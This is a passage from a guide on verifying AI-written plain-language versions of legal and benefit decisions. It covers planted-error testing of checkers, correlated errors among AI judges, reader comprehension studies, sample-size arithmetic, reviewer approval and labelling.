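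Before relying on a checker, an agency needs to know which errors it misses. To find out, staff can start with plain-language versions that people have compared with the decision line by line and approved. They make copies with one known error in each, run the checker on the approved versions and the copies, and count missed errors and false alarms separately for each type of change. For the invented notice, the copies could include these changes.

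| Change to an approved version | What it tests | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| "Going down" becomes "ending" | Changed outcome | Flag |
| "By 31 May" becomes "by 2 June" | Wrong deadline | Flag |
| The sentence about keeping $291 disappears, but 1 April stays as the start date | Omission with a trace | Flag |
| "May have to repay" becomes "will have to repay" | Lost uncertainty | Flag |
| "You told us late" appears after the reason | Unsupported reason | Flag |
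| "You must ask by 31 May" becomes "The last day to ask is 31 May" | Harmless rewording | No flag |

The harmless rewordings matter as much as the errors, because a checker that flags everything would catch every planted error.

When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44 per cent of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Another person should therefore confirm each planted omission. The set should also include omissions that leave a trace, like the one with 1 April, because checkers find these hardest.

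A few dozen examples are too few to establish that a checker has a low miss rate. If it catches all of 30 planted omissions, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it catches all of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. An agency that sends thousands of letters from one template can justify that much testing for its few most important units.

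Planted errors can also differ from the ones models make in practice. Fox and colleagues found that none of the pass marks they had set using planted errors carried over to notes from commercial products. The agency should therefore expand the test set with real mistakes that staff, legal aid workers and readers report, and rerun it whenever a supplier updates either model.

### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

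An AI judge is a weak check if it misreads the same sentences as the model that wrote the plain-language version. In the hypothetical housing letter, a request for payslips came just before a refusal, so a model could naturally infer that the refusal was "because you did not send your payslips". An AI judge that makes the same inference will mark that reason as supported.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those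 weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Using a panel of AI judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels choose the better of two answers and measured how far their errors coincided. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

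> Effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Their ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, made errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92 per cent on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of any panel on that test, which is a reason to use strong models, but the correlation is a reason not to treat a unanimous verdict as three separate confirmations. The judges were choosing between answers, which is a different task from checking a letter, so the exact figures may not carry over.

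Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The vendor of one decision model had warned that it might read negation and the scope of a rule too literally. Language models instructed to pay attention to negation and scope still repeated nearly all of the errors that this model had made confidently.

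Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. An agency's planted errors can serve this purpose if people write at least some of them, because a model is unlikely to plant the kinds of errors it cannot detect. Requiring the AI judge to copy out the words that support each reason also helps. In the payslips example, it could copy out only a request and a refusal, with no "because" between them, and a person could see in seconds that the link was missing.

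## Testing whether readers understand the decision

A plain-language version can pass every check against the decision and still leave readers unsure what happened. In 2014 a Dutch filling-station owner, Ewout Klok, tried on live radio to work out from a ruling on his own case whether he could sell alcohol. A line about his legal costs gave him hope, but then he got stuck on a sentence saying that the legal effects of the decision remained in force, and he could not find the answer. Van der Bruggen (2025) explains in *Sprekende uitspraken*, a doctoral dissertation on making Dutch judgments easier to understand, that to an administrative lawyer this sentence meant Klok could not sell alcohol.

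A comprehension test looks for this kind of failure. People read the text, answer questions about the decision, and someone marks their answers.

### Taking the questions from the decision

The questions and correct answers must come from the original decision, because readers can fully understand a summary that is wrong. For example, the faulty version of the invented SNAP notice added that the household had reported its earnings late and left out the chance to keep $291. If a tester wrote the questions from that version, the answer key would include late reporting and no question would cover the $291. Readers could then answer every question correctly and still lose $123 a month because they didn't know they had a chance to keep the $291.

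The list of content units already holds the material for the test. Whoever writes the questions should work from that list alone. For the invented notice, five questions would cover the main points:

| Topic | Question | Correct answer | Wrong option to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens to the household's SNAP in April? | It falls to $168 | It stops |
| Reason | Why is the office making this change? | Reported earnings rose to $1,450 a month | The household reported its earnings late |
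| Next step | What can the household do if it disagrees? | Ask the Office of Hearings for a hearing | Nothing, because the decision is final |
| Deadline | What is the last day to ask for a hearing? | 31 May | 31 March |
| Condition | If the household asks on 20 April, how much does it get while it waits? | $168 | $291 |

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question work best when they match mistakes that a model or a hurried reader could easily make. If most readers of the AI version choose "The household reported its earnings late", the mistake probably comes from the text rather than the readers.

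The question about 20 April is the hardest because readers can't copy the answer from the notice. They have to connect the date of the change with the condition for keeping the old benefit. Van der Bruggen calls this deep understanding, as opposed to surface understanding of what the text states, and argues that people need it to judge whether a decision is right. Her tests had ten statements for each kind of understanding.

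Questions about the reasons for a decision should be specific to the case. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 Chinese people who had been through court proceedings, and 24 of them had trouble following the passages about which evidence the court accepted. One man who had lost a debt case complained that AI tools only explained legal terms to him, when he wanted to know why his screenshots of bank transfers had not been enough. Asking him why the court rejected the screenshots would test whether a simplified judgment had helped him, but asking him what evidence is would not.

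A question that repeats a phrase from the original letter favours people who have the original, because they can find the answer by matching words. Short, neutral questions avoid this. Open questions reveal misunderstandings that the tester did not foresee, but someone has to mark the answers, ideally without knowing which version each person read. Chen and colleagues gave two points for a complete answer, one for a partly correct answer and none for a wrong one, using a key they had written in advance.

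The questions are worth trying out before the real test. In one of van der Bruggen's experiments, readers averaged 8.5 out of 10 on the surface questions, which left little room for a better text to raise scores, so she made some of them harder for a later experiment. Testers can also give the questions to people who haven't read any version of the decision. If those people do well on a question, it measures general knowledge or is easy to guess.

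Testers also have to decide whether people may look back at the text. Van der Bruggen's readers could not, while Chen and colleagues' readers had the judgment in front of them. People usually keep a benefit letter, so letting them look back is more realistic. However, people will not look up a deadline if they do not know it exists. A sensible compromise is to take the letter away, ask "Is there anything you need to do, and by when?", and then return it for the remaining questions.

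Results for critical units should appear separately, because a good average can hide a deadline that most readers got wrong.

### Comparing three versions and recording confidence

A useful test has three groups, each reading a different version of the decision: the original, a rewrite by a person, or the AI version. Comparing the AI version only with the original is too easy a test, since almost any competent rewrite of a bad letter should be easier to understand. The human rewrite shows how much better the text could be. Software should assign people to groups at random, and nobody should read two versions of the same decision, because they would carry over what they learned from the first.

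Each answer also needs a confidence rating, such as "sure", "fairly sure" or "guessing". These invented results for the deadline question show why:

| Result, per 100 readers | Original | Human rewrite | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong or "don't know", and unsure | 30 | 18 | 7 |
| Wrong but sure | 10 | 7 | 18 |

The human rewrite and the AI version have the same accuracy, but the AI version leaves more than twice as many people sure of a wrong date. Someone who is unsure may phone the office or ask a friend, while someone who is sure of the wrong date will miss the deadline. For the same reason, a "don't know" option is better than forcing people to guess. Van der Bruggen offered one, asked people not to guess, and gave points only for correct answers.

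### What human rewriting achieves

Dutch researchers have tested rewritten judgments on readers since 1998, and their results are a good benchmark for AI versions. Changing only the style achieved little in an early experiment by Malsch, de Poot and colleagues, which van der Bruggen reviews. The researchers shortened sentences, replaced archaic words and made passive sentences active in three criminal judgments, but kept the content, order and legal terms. Among the 73 readers, those without legal training found the new versions clearer and remembered slightly more, but did not understand them better. Almost half of these readers still did not know what the different parts of a judgment were for.

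A more thorough rewrite did much better. Geerlings and van Montfort (2020), in *What exactly did the judge decide?*, simplified the language of an administrative judgment, explained the procedure, described the practical consequences and answered the main question early. Two judges and a court clerk checked the result. Half of the 106 respondents read the original and half read the rewrite, and both groups answered the same four questions. Thirty per cent of those who read the original understood the judge's reasons, compared with 70 per cent of those who read the rewrite. Readers of the rewrite also estimated more accurately how much they had understood.

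With about 53 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be between about 23 and 57 percentage points. Even the bottom of that range would be a large improvement for someone deciding whether to appeal. But the experiment used only one judgment, and because it changed everything at once, it cannot show which change helped.

Van der Bruggen designed her experiments to separate the effects of three changes: simpler language, a conclusion near the start, and an added explanation of the legal rules. She wrote eight versions each of an administrative and a civil judgment, covering every combination of these changes. In the administrative case, a church minister wanted to deduct the cost of his morning coat from his taxable income as work clothing. In the civil case, a car park operator demanded €450 from a car owner whose son-in-law had left without paying by driving out close behind another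 car.

Van der Bruggen changed the language substantially. In the English translation on Utrecht University's *PhD defence Geerke van der Bruggen*, one sentence about the charge for tailgating goes from 51 words to 24. She also explained or avoided legal terms, which the earlier experiment had left unchanged. Judges checked an earlier draft of each rewrite, but not the final wording.

In all, 209 people read a version of the tax case and 198 read a version of the parking case. The table gives the average number of deep-understanding statements, out of ten, that readers judged correctly without and with each change.

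| Change | Tax case | Parking case |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 5.30 to 6.08 | 6.41 to 7.30 |
| Added explanation of the rules | 5.19 to 6.15 | 6.50 to 7.24 |
| Conclusion near the start | No reliable effect | 7.28 to 6.43 |

Simpler language and added explanation each raised scores by between about 0.7 and one point out of ten. That is a modest gain for careful work by a specialist who has advised Dutch courts for years, and matching it would be a good result for an AI version. Van der Bruggen had expected changes to content and structure to matter much more than changes to language, and she acknowledges that she was wrong.

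Moving the conclusion to the start is standard advice, but it lowered understanding in the parking case. She explains that the court dismissed the claim for lack of supporting facts, which makes little sense to a reader who does not yet know who has to prove what. The drop in understanding disappeared in two smaller follow-up experiments, in which she repeated the conclusion at the end. A benefit letter with a simple outcome may not have this problem, which would be easy to test.

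The gain from explaining the rules came from material added to the judgment, and a language model would have to supply that material from general knowledge. Judges had reviewed van der Bruggen's explanations, and an agency that wants the same benefit should have its lawyers approve an explanation for each type of decision.

### What tests of AI versions have found

An early test of AI summaries looked promising, though its readers had to do very little. In July 2023, Ash, Kesari and colleagues recruited 120 people through an online panel for *Translating Legalese* (2024), half of them without a college degree. Each person read about five US Supreme Court cases. For each case, they randomly received either a summary from the legal website Justia, written by legal professionals, or one written by GPT-4 at a seventh-grade reading level.

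The researchers asked two factual questions about each case. Some 96 per cent of readers could name the area of law, whichever summary they had read. The other question was whether the judges had ruled for or against something, such as abortion rights. People who read GPT-4's summaries answered it correctly about 80 per cent of the time, 11 per cent more often than people who read Justia's.

This question had only two possible answers, so a reader who guessed would be right about half the time. The 15 cases were also famous, and the Court had decided one of them, on race in university admissions, only weeks before the survey. Some correct answers probably came from the news, though random assignment should have kept this from favouring either summary. Neither question tested whether readers knew the Court's reasons, and the study did not test the original opinions.

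A lawyer had read all the AI summaries and found them satisfactory before the survey began, so the result applies to summaries with professional approval. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and the study is now mainly useful as an example of a sound basic design with questions that were too easy.

Chen and colleagues asked harder questions three years later. Their system, JudgmentLens, displays an AI-written summary, a timeline and a table of the evidence beside the judgment, and links each point to the passage that supports it. Sixteen people without legal training read two 14-page criminal judgments about theft, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in JudgmentLens, and the researchers varied the order. Five questions covered the outcome, the disputed issues, the evidence, any obligations or time limits, and what could happen next.

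| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Effort and strain, out of 7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Understanding as readers rated it, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Marked answers, out of 10 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The first three differences were statistically reliable, but the difference in marked answers was not, because the true change could have been anything from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.2. Because the study had only 16 people, Chen and colleagues rightly claim neither that the tool improved understanding nor that understanding stayed the same. If the true effect was the size they observed, they would have needed about 36 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

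Here too, the researchers had removed much of the risk before the test by checking the facts, rulings, obligations and linked passages that participants would see against the judgments.

Later in the study, the same people read a third judgment with help from the DeepSeek chatbot. Everyone read the same judgment, and read it last, so these results cannot be compared with the others. The participants' comments are still useful, because many people now paste official letters into chatbots. One participant did not know which points were important, so did not know what to ask. Another found it tiring to check the answers because the chatbot did not show where in the judgment each statement came from. A person whose letter has two deadlines may ask about only one, and a comprehension test that gives people good questions would not reveal that. Testers could also have people put their own questions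 to the chatbot first, then test what they learned.

Neither study compared an AI rewrite with both the original and a human rewrite. Ash and colleagues did not include the original, and Chen and colleagues did not include a human rewrite. Both studies used court judgments, so they cannot show how well people understand a simplified benefit letter with an appeal deadline.

### How many readers a test needs

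The number of readers depends mostly on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose 60 per cent of people get the deadline right from the original letter, and the agency wants to know whether the AI version raises this to 70 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. These two choices produce the constant 7.85 in the usual formula:

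> Readers per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions of correct answers. If they are 0.6 and 0.7, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 readers per group. A test with three versions would need about 1,050 readers.

| Change in correct answers | Readers per group |
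|---|---|
| 60 to 80 per cent | About 80 |
| 60 to 70 per cent | About 350 |
| 60 to 65 per cent | About 1,470 |

Halving the difference a study is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. Showing that an AI version is about as good as a human rewrite also takes many people. If both really produce 70 per cent correct answers, an agency would need about 1,300 people per group to be reasonably confident that the AI version is no more than five percentage points worse. A small study that finds "no significant difference" does not provide that confidence.

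Van der Bruggen could use about 200 people per experiment because she compared average scores over ten statements, which vary less than a single right or wrong answer. This works well for testing whether a style of writing is effective in general. To test a single critical unit, such as the last day to appeal, an agency needs the larger samples. A test of that size is reasonable for a template that goes to a hundred thousand households. Letters that a model writes afresh each time are harder to test, because the results for one letter show little about the next. The sample would have to include many different letters as well as many readers.

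### Why ratings cannot replace answers

Asking people whether a text is clear is much easier than testing whether they understood it, but the two methods often give different results. Van der Bruggen describes a study by Poot in which 63 Dutch secondary school pupils read three judgments that judges had written especially for children. Three-quarters of the pupils rated the texts as understandable, but no more than a quarter scored well on the comprehension questions. In another study, 834 people rated criminal judgments in a newer, more fully reasoned format as easier to understand than older ones, but understood them hardly any better.

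People who rate a text as clear tend to understand it a little better. In van der Bruggen's two main experiments, the correlation between how clear readers found a text and how deeply they understood it was 0.32 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is too weak for ratings to replace a comprehension test. Readers in Chen and colleagues' study also felt that they understood much more with JudgmentLens, but the evidence from their marked answers was uncertain. Ratings also cannot reveal an invented reason, because the sentence that contains it may be perfectly clear.

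Ratings of trust and fairness are even less suitable. In van der Bruggen's experiments, simpler language made people more likely to accept the decision because the text felt clear, and deep understanding made no separate difference. Adding an explanation of the rules improved understanding but did not increase acceptance.

She sees this as good news for courts. She thinks people are reassured when a judge appears to be giving them the means to check the decision. That may be true of readers with no stake in the case, like hers. But a smoother letter would harm someone whose benefit had been cut by mistake if it made the mistake easier to accept. If an agency introduces AI versions and then receives fewer appeals, that doesn't prove people understand their letters. The number would also fall if the letters had become more convincing or had stopped mentioning appeals.

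Instructions to the model can affect ratings too. Ash and colleagues told GPT-4 to write so that a reader would agree with the Court's logic and conclusion. They wanted to present the majority's view faithfully, because earlier drafts had added counterarguments and commentary. Readers found the summaries clearer than Justia's and were more willing to share them with a friend. The persuasive style may account for part of that preference, which is a good reason to avoid such instructions in any version an agency sends to the losing side.

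Ratings still have some use because people may not read a letter they find frightening or exhausting, and a letter that takes less effort to read is better if people understand it at least as well. Testers should ask for ratings after the factual questions and report them separately.

### Who takes the test

Online panels supply hundreds of readers in days, but these readers differ from many of the people who receive official decisions. Van der Bruggen's participants were about 30 years old on average, and around 70 per cent had a higher education. She excluded anyone with reading difficulties and limits her conclusions to skilled readers. A readability tool estimated that the language of the original tax judgment was too hard for 82 per cent of Dutch readers, and that the simplified versions were still too hard for about 31 per cent. Few of that 31 per cent would have been in her sample.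 In one of the follow-up experiments, people with larger vocabularies understood more, so the choice of readers affects the result.

Chen and colleagues' 16 participants were all under 36 and had at least a college-level education. Ash and colleagues did better by ensuring that half of their readers had no degree. That half had a stronger preference for GPT-4's summaries, but the paper reported this comparison only for ratings. An agency should report correct answers separately for people with less schooling, since a plain-language version could help only graduates.

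Panel members also have nothing at stake in the decision. *Naar een visueel vonnis?* (Oomen-Delhaye, Vriend and de Graaf, 2024) is a Dutch experiment on adding images, typography and blocks of colour to a ruling, and its readers were not parties to the case either. Someone whose rent depends on a letter may read it more carefully than a person paid €3 to answer a survey, or may be too upset to take it in. Panel results may therefore overstate or understate how well the people affected would understand a decision.

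Van der Bruggen describes an extreme example from a Dutch court. A driver had killed a small girl and her grandparents, and the girl's father listened for more than half an hour to a judgment he could hardly follow. The judge then explained that the sentence reflected what courts usually impose in similar cases. At the words "community service", the father threw a chair. A lawyer would have recognised the explanation as a reference to sentencing guidelines, which exist so that courts treat people equally. Van der Bruggen thinks the father probably heard it as indifference to his loss. Test readers with no connection to the case would not have reacted like that, though some might have got a question about the guidelines wrong.

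Scottish government work on decision letters began with people who had waited months for a decision after gathering documents and sharing details of their health. *Moving beyond clear and simple to reach overwhelmed users* (Broome, 2026) quotes a case study of this work by the content designer Sarah Waterfield. In the case study, research showed that in the first five seconds after opening the letter, clients noticed little beyond a bright pink box with the words "Notice of determination", the logo and the address. The team then made prototypes and tested them with users.

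A tester could apply the same idea to an AI version by showing someone the letter for five seconds, taking it away and asking what it was about. If the person remembers only the logo, even a faithful explanation on page two may not help. Once they have had time to read the letter, the tester can ask about the outcome, the reason and the deadline.

Real recipients are hard to recruit. Van der Bruggen also persuaded two courts to enclose questionnaires with their administrative rulings. The members of the public who replied were unusually well educated, and many had been through legal proceedings before. She could not rule out that only confident readers had answered. People who cannot follow a ruling are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so testers have to find them through legal aid offices, food banks, adult literacy classes and disability organisations.

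People with a learning disability, such as the parents in *Re B*, need a different kind of test. The published record includes no formal test of what those parents understood, and twenty written statements would mostly have measured their reading and memory. An intermediary could instead ask them to explain in their own words, one topic at a time, what the judge decided and what happens next. The intermediary could write down the answers for someone else to compare with the judgment.

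Such a test needs fewer than 350 people because it is meant to find faults, not measure a difference. If a sentence misleads one reader in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten readers will be misled. The tester can then rewrite the sentence and test it on ten new people.

Nobody should leave a test with a wrong idea about their own rights. Testers can avoid most of this risk by using an invented notice, or an old decision whose deadlines have passed, with people who have received similar letters. Some of them will still apply what they read to their own case, so the tester should give everyone the correct answers before they leave, including those who felt sure of their answers.

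## Deciding whether a version can be sent

After checkers and test readers have finished, a person still has to decide whether to send the plain-language version. The court or agency should settle in advance who that person is, what they compare the version with, and what happens if they refuse it.

### Who approves the text

At the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal, the Canadian province's highest court, a judge decides whether an AI-written case summary can be published. From November 2024 through March 2025, the court tested a tool from the legal technology company Lexum that writes these summaries. It published a summary only after the judge who had chaired the panel approved it, as Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Lawyer survey*. The court has since adopted AI summaries permanently.

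The chair heard the appeal and took part in the decision, so they can recognise a finding that the panel never made. The judge who wrote the reasons, who may be someone else, would be an even better reviewer because they know which qualifications are deliberate. The work is manageable for a court the size of the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its panels decided 75 appeals by judgment that year, so checking every summary at half an hour each would take less than 40 hours. About 43 per cent of panel hearings involved someone without a lawyer, so for some parties a summary may be the only account of the judgment they can follow.

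English judges have a similar duty. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, covers the tools judges use. According to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, it requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. A steering group assesses new uses and provides a way to raise concerns, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The judiciary's pilots included writing in accessible language and tested how much human checking AI output needs, but neither news report gives the results.

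The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. Its only advice on summaries is to take care that they are accurate. Judges also need a method for checking, because that advice already applied when Hesford published the two versions in *Re B*, which the advocates had accepted despite the errors.

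Judges have an easier task when they check AI suggestions for anonymising a judgment than when they check an AI-written plain-language version. For anonymisation, the judge writes the judgment in the normal way, then the tool suggests changes and the judge decides whether to use them, as Sir Colin Birss explained in a speech covered by New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). Each suggestion affects a few words, so the judge can compare it with the original. A plain-language version changes almost every sentence, so the judge has to approve a whole new text.

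An agency's reviewer should have access to the case file and the authority to refuse the version. The reviewer should apply the pass-or-fail rule for unsupported statements and critical units, and a manager who is short of time should not be able to overrule the result. If nobody has approved the version by the posting date, the agency should send the official decision on time without it. Some recipients will then struggle with the original or paste it into a chatbot, so the agency should have a standard leaflet, written by people, to enclose instead.

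### Do reviewers catch errors?

An approval step protects readers only if reviewers notice mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how correct and incorrect AI suggestions affected 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had an average of four years' experience. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and set the share of correct ones at ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

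| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49 per cent |
| 53 to 73 per cent correct | 57 per cent |
| 80 to 93 per cent correct | 73 per cent |
| 96 to 100 per cent correct | 76 per cent |

The chatbot helped on average. To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised the figure to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, where the control group did best, a wrong suggestion cut correct answers by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain, but many caseworkers gave a wrong answer to a question they could probably have answered alone.

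The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking the suggestions. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65 per cent of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

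Reviewing a letter should be easier than this test, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools, while a reviewer can look up a date in the decision. But that helps only if the reviewer looks, and 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a deliberately difficult attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because they thought this better reflected the competing demands of real casework.

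A trial in Colorado shows why an agency shouldn't judge its review process by how staff feel about the AI tool. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Department of Labor and the state's unemployment insurance agency on the trial, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Their tool drafted the follow-up questions that adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, send to workers and employers, but it did not write decision letters.

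Eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it, and the starting condition was random. Six members of the agency's quality staff then compared pairs of drafts without knowing how they had been written. The trial produced 788 drafts and 1,598 comparisons.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them only four seconds per draft on average, which could easily be chance, and the quality staff had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. All eight thought it important to edit the tool's questions, and in complex cases the editing used up the time saved. The tool may have helped weaker staff more. Two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed wrote clearly better drafts with it.

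The quality staff also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 56 per cent to 26. Magesh and colleagues suggest this may be because the participants were unusually skilled, had no backlog, or took more care because they were in a trial. Any of these could also make reviewers perform better in a pilot than in everyday work. At the Home Office, less checking was done after the pilot.

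An agency can measure how many errors reviewers catch during normal work by adding versions with known errors to their queue and removing those versions before posting. If 2 per cent of 100,000 versions contain a critical error and reviewers catch a third of them, the best rate for physicians in the study that Fox and colleagues cite, about 1,330 letters with critical errors would still go out.

### What helps a reviewer

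The reviewer should read the decision before the AI version and write down the value it gives for each critical unit. For the invented SNAP notice, that means writing "31 May" beside the hearing deadline before seeing the model's date. A reviewer who has already written down a date has to explain any difference. Schroeder and colleagues found that people shown AI labels first mostly repeated them, and the caseworkers' results suggest the same tendency.

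The next step is the two passes of the comparison, which links make faster. Linking each statement to a paragraph of the decision exposes invented reasons, because they have no paragraph to link to. An omitted unit has no sentence to link from, so the review screen also needs links from each unit on the list to the sentence that expresses it, with a visible blank where there is none.

Links can also make a wrong statement look supported. Copilot's wrong reason for the finding of poor care in *Re B* could have been linked to two real passages. The reviewer has to read the linked passage and check whether it supports the whole statement. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding exact quotations from policy documents to chatbot answers and are studying whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. They warn that any benefit depends on staff having the time and motivation to follow up the quotations.

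An automatic checker is useful here, but its verdicts can influence a reviewer just as a chatbot's suggestions do. A reviewer who sees a green tick beside a wrong deadline may accept the deadline. It would be safer to show the checker's results only after the reviewer has recorded their own. The same applies to a second reviewer. Two reviewers who each independently miss half of the errors would together miss a quarter, but the second check is much less useful if that reviewer can see the first one's signature.

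### How many clean letters are enough

Agencies that cannot review every letter often check a sample. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen letters and find no critical errors. If 3 per cent of all the letters were wrong, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of drawing 100 clean ones. A clean sample of 100 therefore cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The general formula for a clean sample of n letters is:

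> Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Letters checked, all clean | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong letters in 100,000, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But to show that fewer than one letter in a thousand has a critical error, an agency needs to check about 3,000 letters and find no critical errors. If it finds one, it needs to check about 4,750 letters in total.

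The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only half, 3,000 apparently clean letters support a limit of 0.2 per cent, not 0.1. The sample also has to include enough of the unusual letters. If one letter in a hundred is about an overpayment, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 such letters. Even if all 30 are clean, the error rate for overpayment letters could be nearly 10 per cent. Errors in these letters can do the most damage, so the agency should sample them separately. It should also start counting again whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because the earlier letters came from a different system.

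Staff also make mistakes when they write plain-language versions by hand, so their error rate is the fair comparison for a standard that allows a critical error in one letter per thousand. An agency that samples staff and model versions in the same way will know whether the model is worse.

### Full review, sampling or templates

The three approaches differ mainly in cost and in who bears the remaining risk. The figures below are based on assumptions of 100,000 letters and ten minutes for each check.

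| Approach | Staff time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Review every letter | About 16,700 hours, or ten full-time staff for a year | Errors that reviewers miss |
| Review a random sample of 3,000 | 500 hours | Errors in the 97,000 letters that nobody reads |
| Approve one fixed template | Days or weeks, once | One mistake reaches every household that gets the template |

Full review is the right choice for court judgments because they are few, each one is different, and the judge already knows the case. Full review is also the only acceptable choice when a model writes each letter from scratch and a mistake could make someone lose their home or income. But reviewers who check similar letters all day will probably become less attentive, so ten full-time staff may provide less protection than you would expect for the money.

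Sampling measures the error rate but doesn't protect people whose letters fall outside the sample. If an agency holds back each batch until staff have checked 100 letters, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 3 per cent, provided the reviewers recognise the errors they see. When the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Sampling can therefore prevent a widespread failure, such as a model update that drops every appeal deadline, but it will usually miss a rare mistake.

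Templates are the best choice for most benefit letters. A model can draft the text once, two people can check it line by line, readers can test it, and ordinary software can then fill in the amounts and dates. The appeal text can be copied from the official wording. The 3,000-letter rule does not apply to the fixed text, because every copy has the same wording. Staff should instead test the parts that vary, using awkward cases such as a benefit of $0, a household with two changes in the same month, or a notice that could be given the wrong template.

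Templates can state a household's reported earnings, but they can't explain unusual facts, such as why an official disbelieved a particular payslip. In those cases, the agency could add a short passage written by the model or the official, and have a person check only that passage. Checking might then take two minutes per letter instead of ten, and only for the letters that need it.

### What to print on the version

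Readers should know that software wrote the text, which document is the official decision, and whom to contact about a mistake. English judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, but a plain-language version goes to the people affected, who may act on it. Hesford told readers in a note that Copilot had produced her plain-language version.

It is harder to decide what to print about differences between the two texts. There are good reasons to include a line stating that the original prevails. Everyone needs to know which text to appeal against, and a model's mistake should not take away a benefit that an official granted. But the line does not protect people who can understand only the simple version, and the authority may later use it to blame them.

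General warnings that AI can make mistakes are also weak protection, and they don't help readers work out which sentence to doubt. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research that found limited evidence that warnings work and some risk that they also reduce trust in correct answers.

A better rule is that the original determines what the authority decided, while the authority bears the cost of errors in its own plain-language version. The label on the invented notice could read:

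> A computer program (AI) wrote this page. A member of our staff checked it against your letter of 2 March. The letter is the official decision. If something on this page looks wrong, call the number at the top. If a mistake on this page made you miss a date or send the wrong papers, tell us and we will help you put it right.

The agency's lawyers should confirm what "put it right" can mean before anyone prints it. Staff may be able to accept a late request, or they may only be able to reopen the decision. The second sentence must also be true of each letter. If the agency checks only a sample, the accurate label for most letters would be "Nobody has checked this page", and an agency that would be embarrassed to print that should reconsider sending the page. The version can also help readers use the original by showing where each critical unit appears in it, for example "Last day to ask for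 a hearing: 31 May (letter, paragraph 3)".

### Correcting a version after it has gone out

Someone will eventually report an error, and the agency can act quickly only if it has kept the right records. For every version, it should store the exact text sent, the decision it came from, the model and prompt or template used, and the reviewer's name. When one reader reports a wrong deadline, staff can then find everyone else who received a letter made from the same template, or by the same model in the same period.

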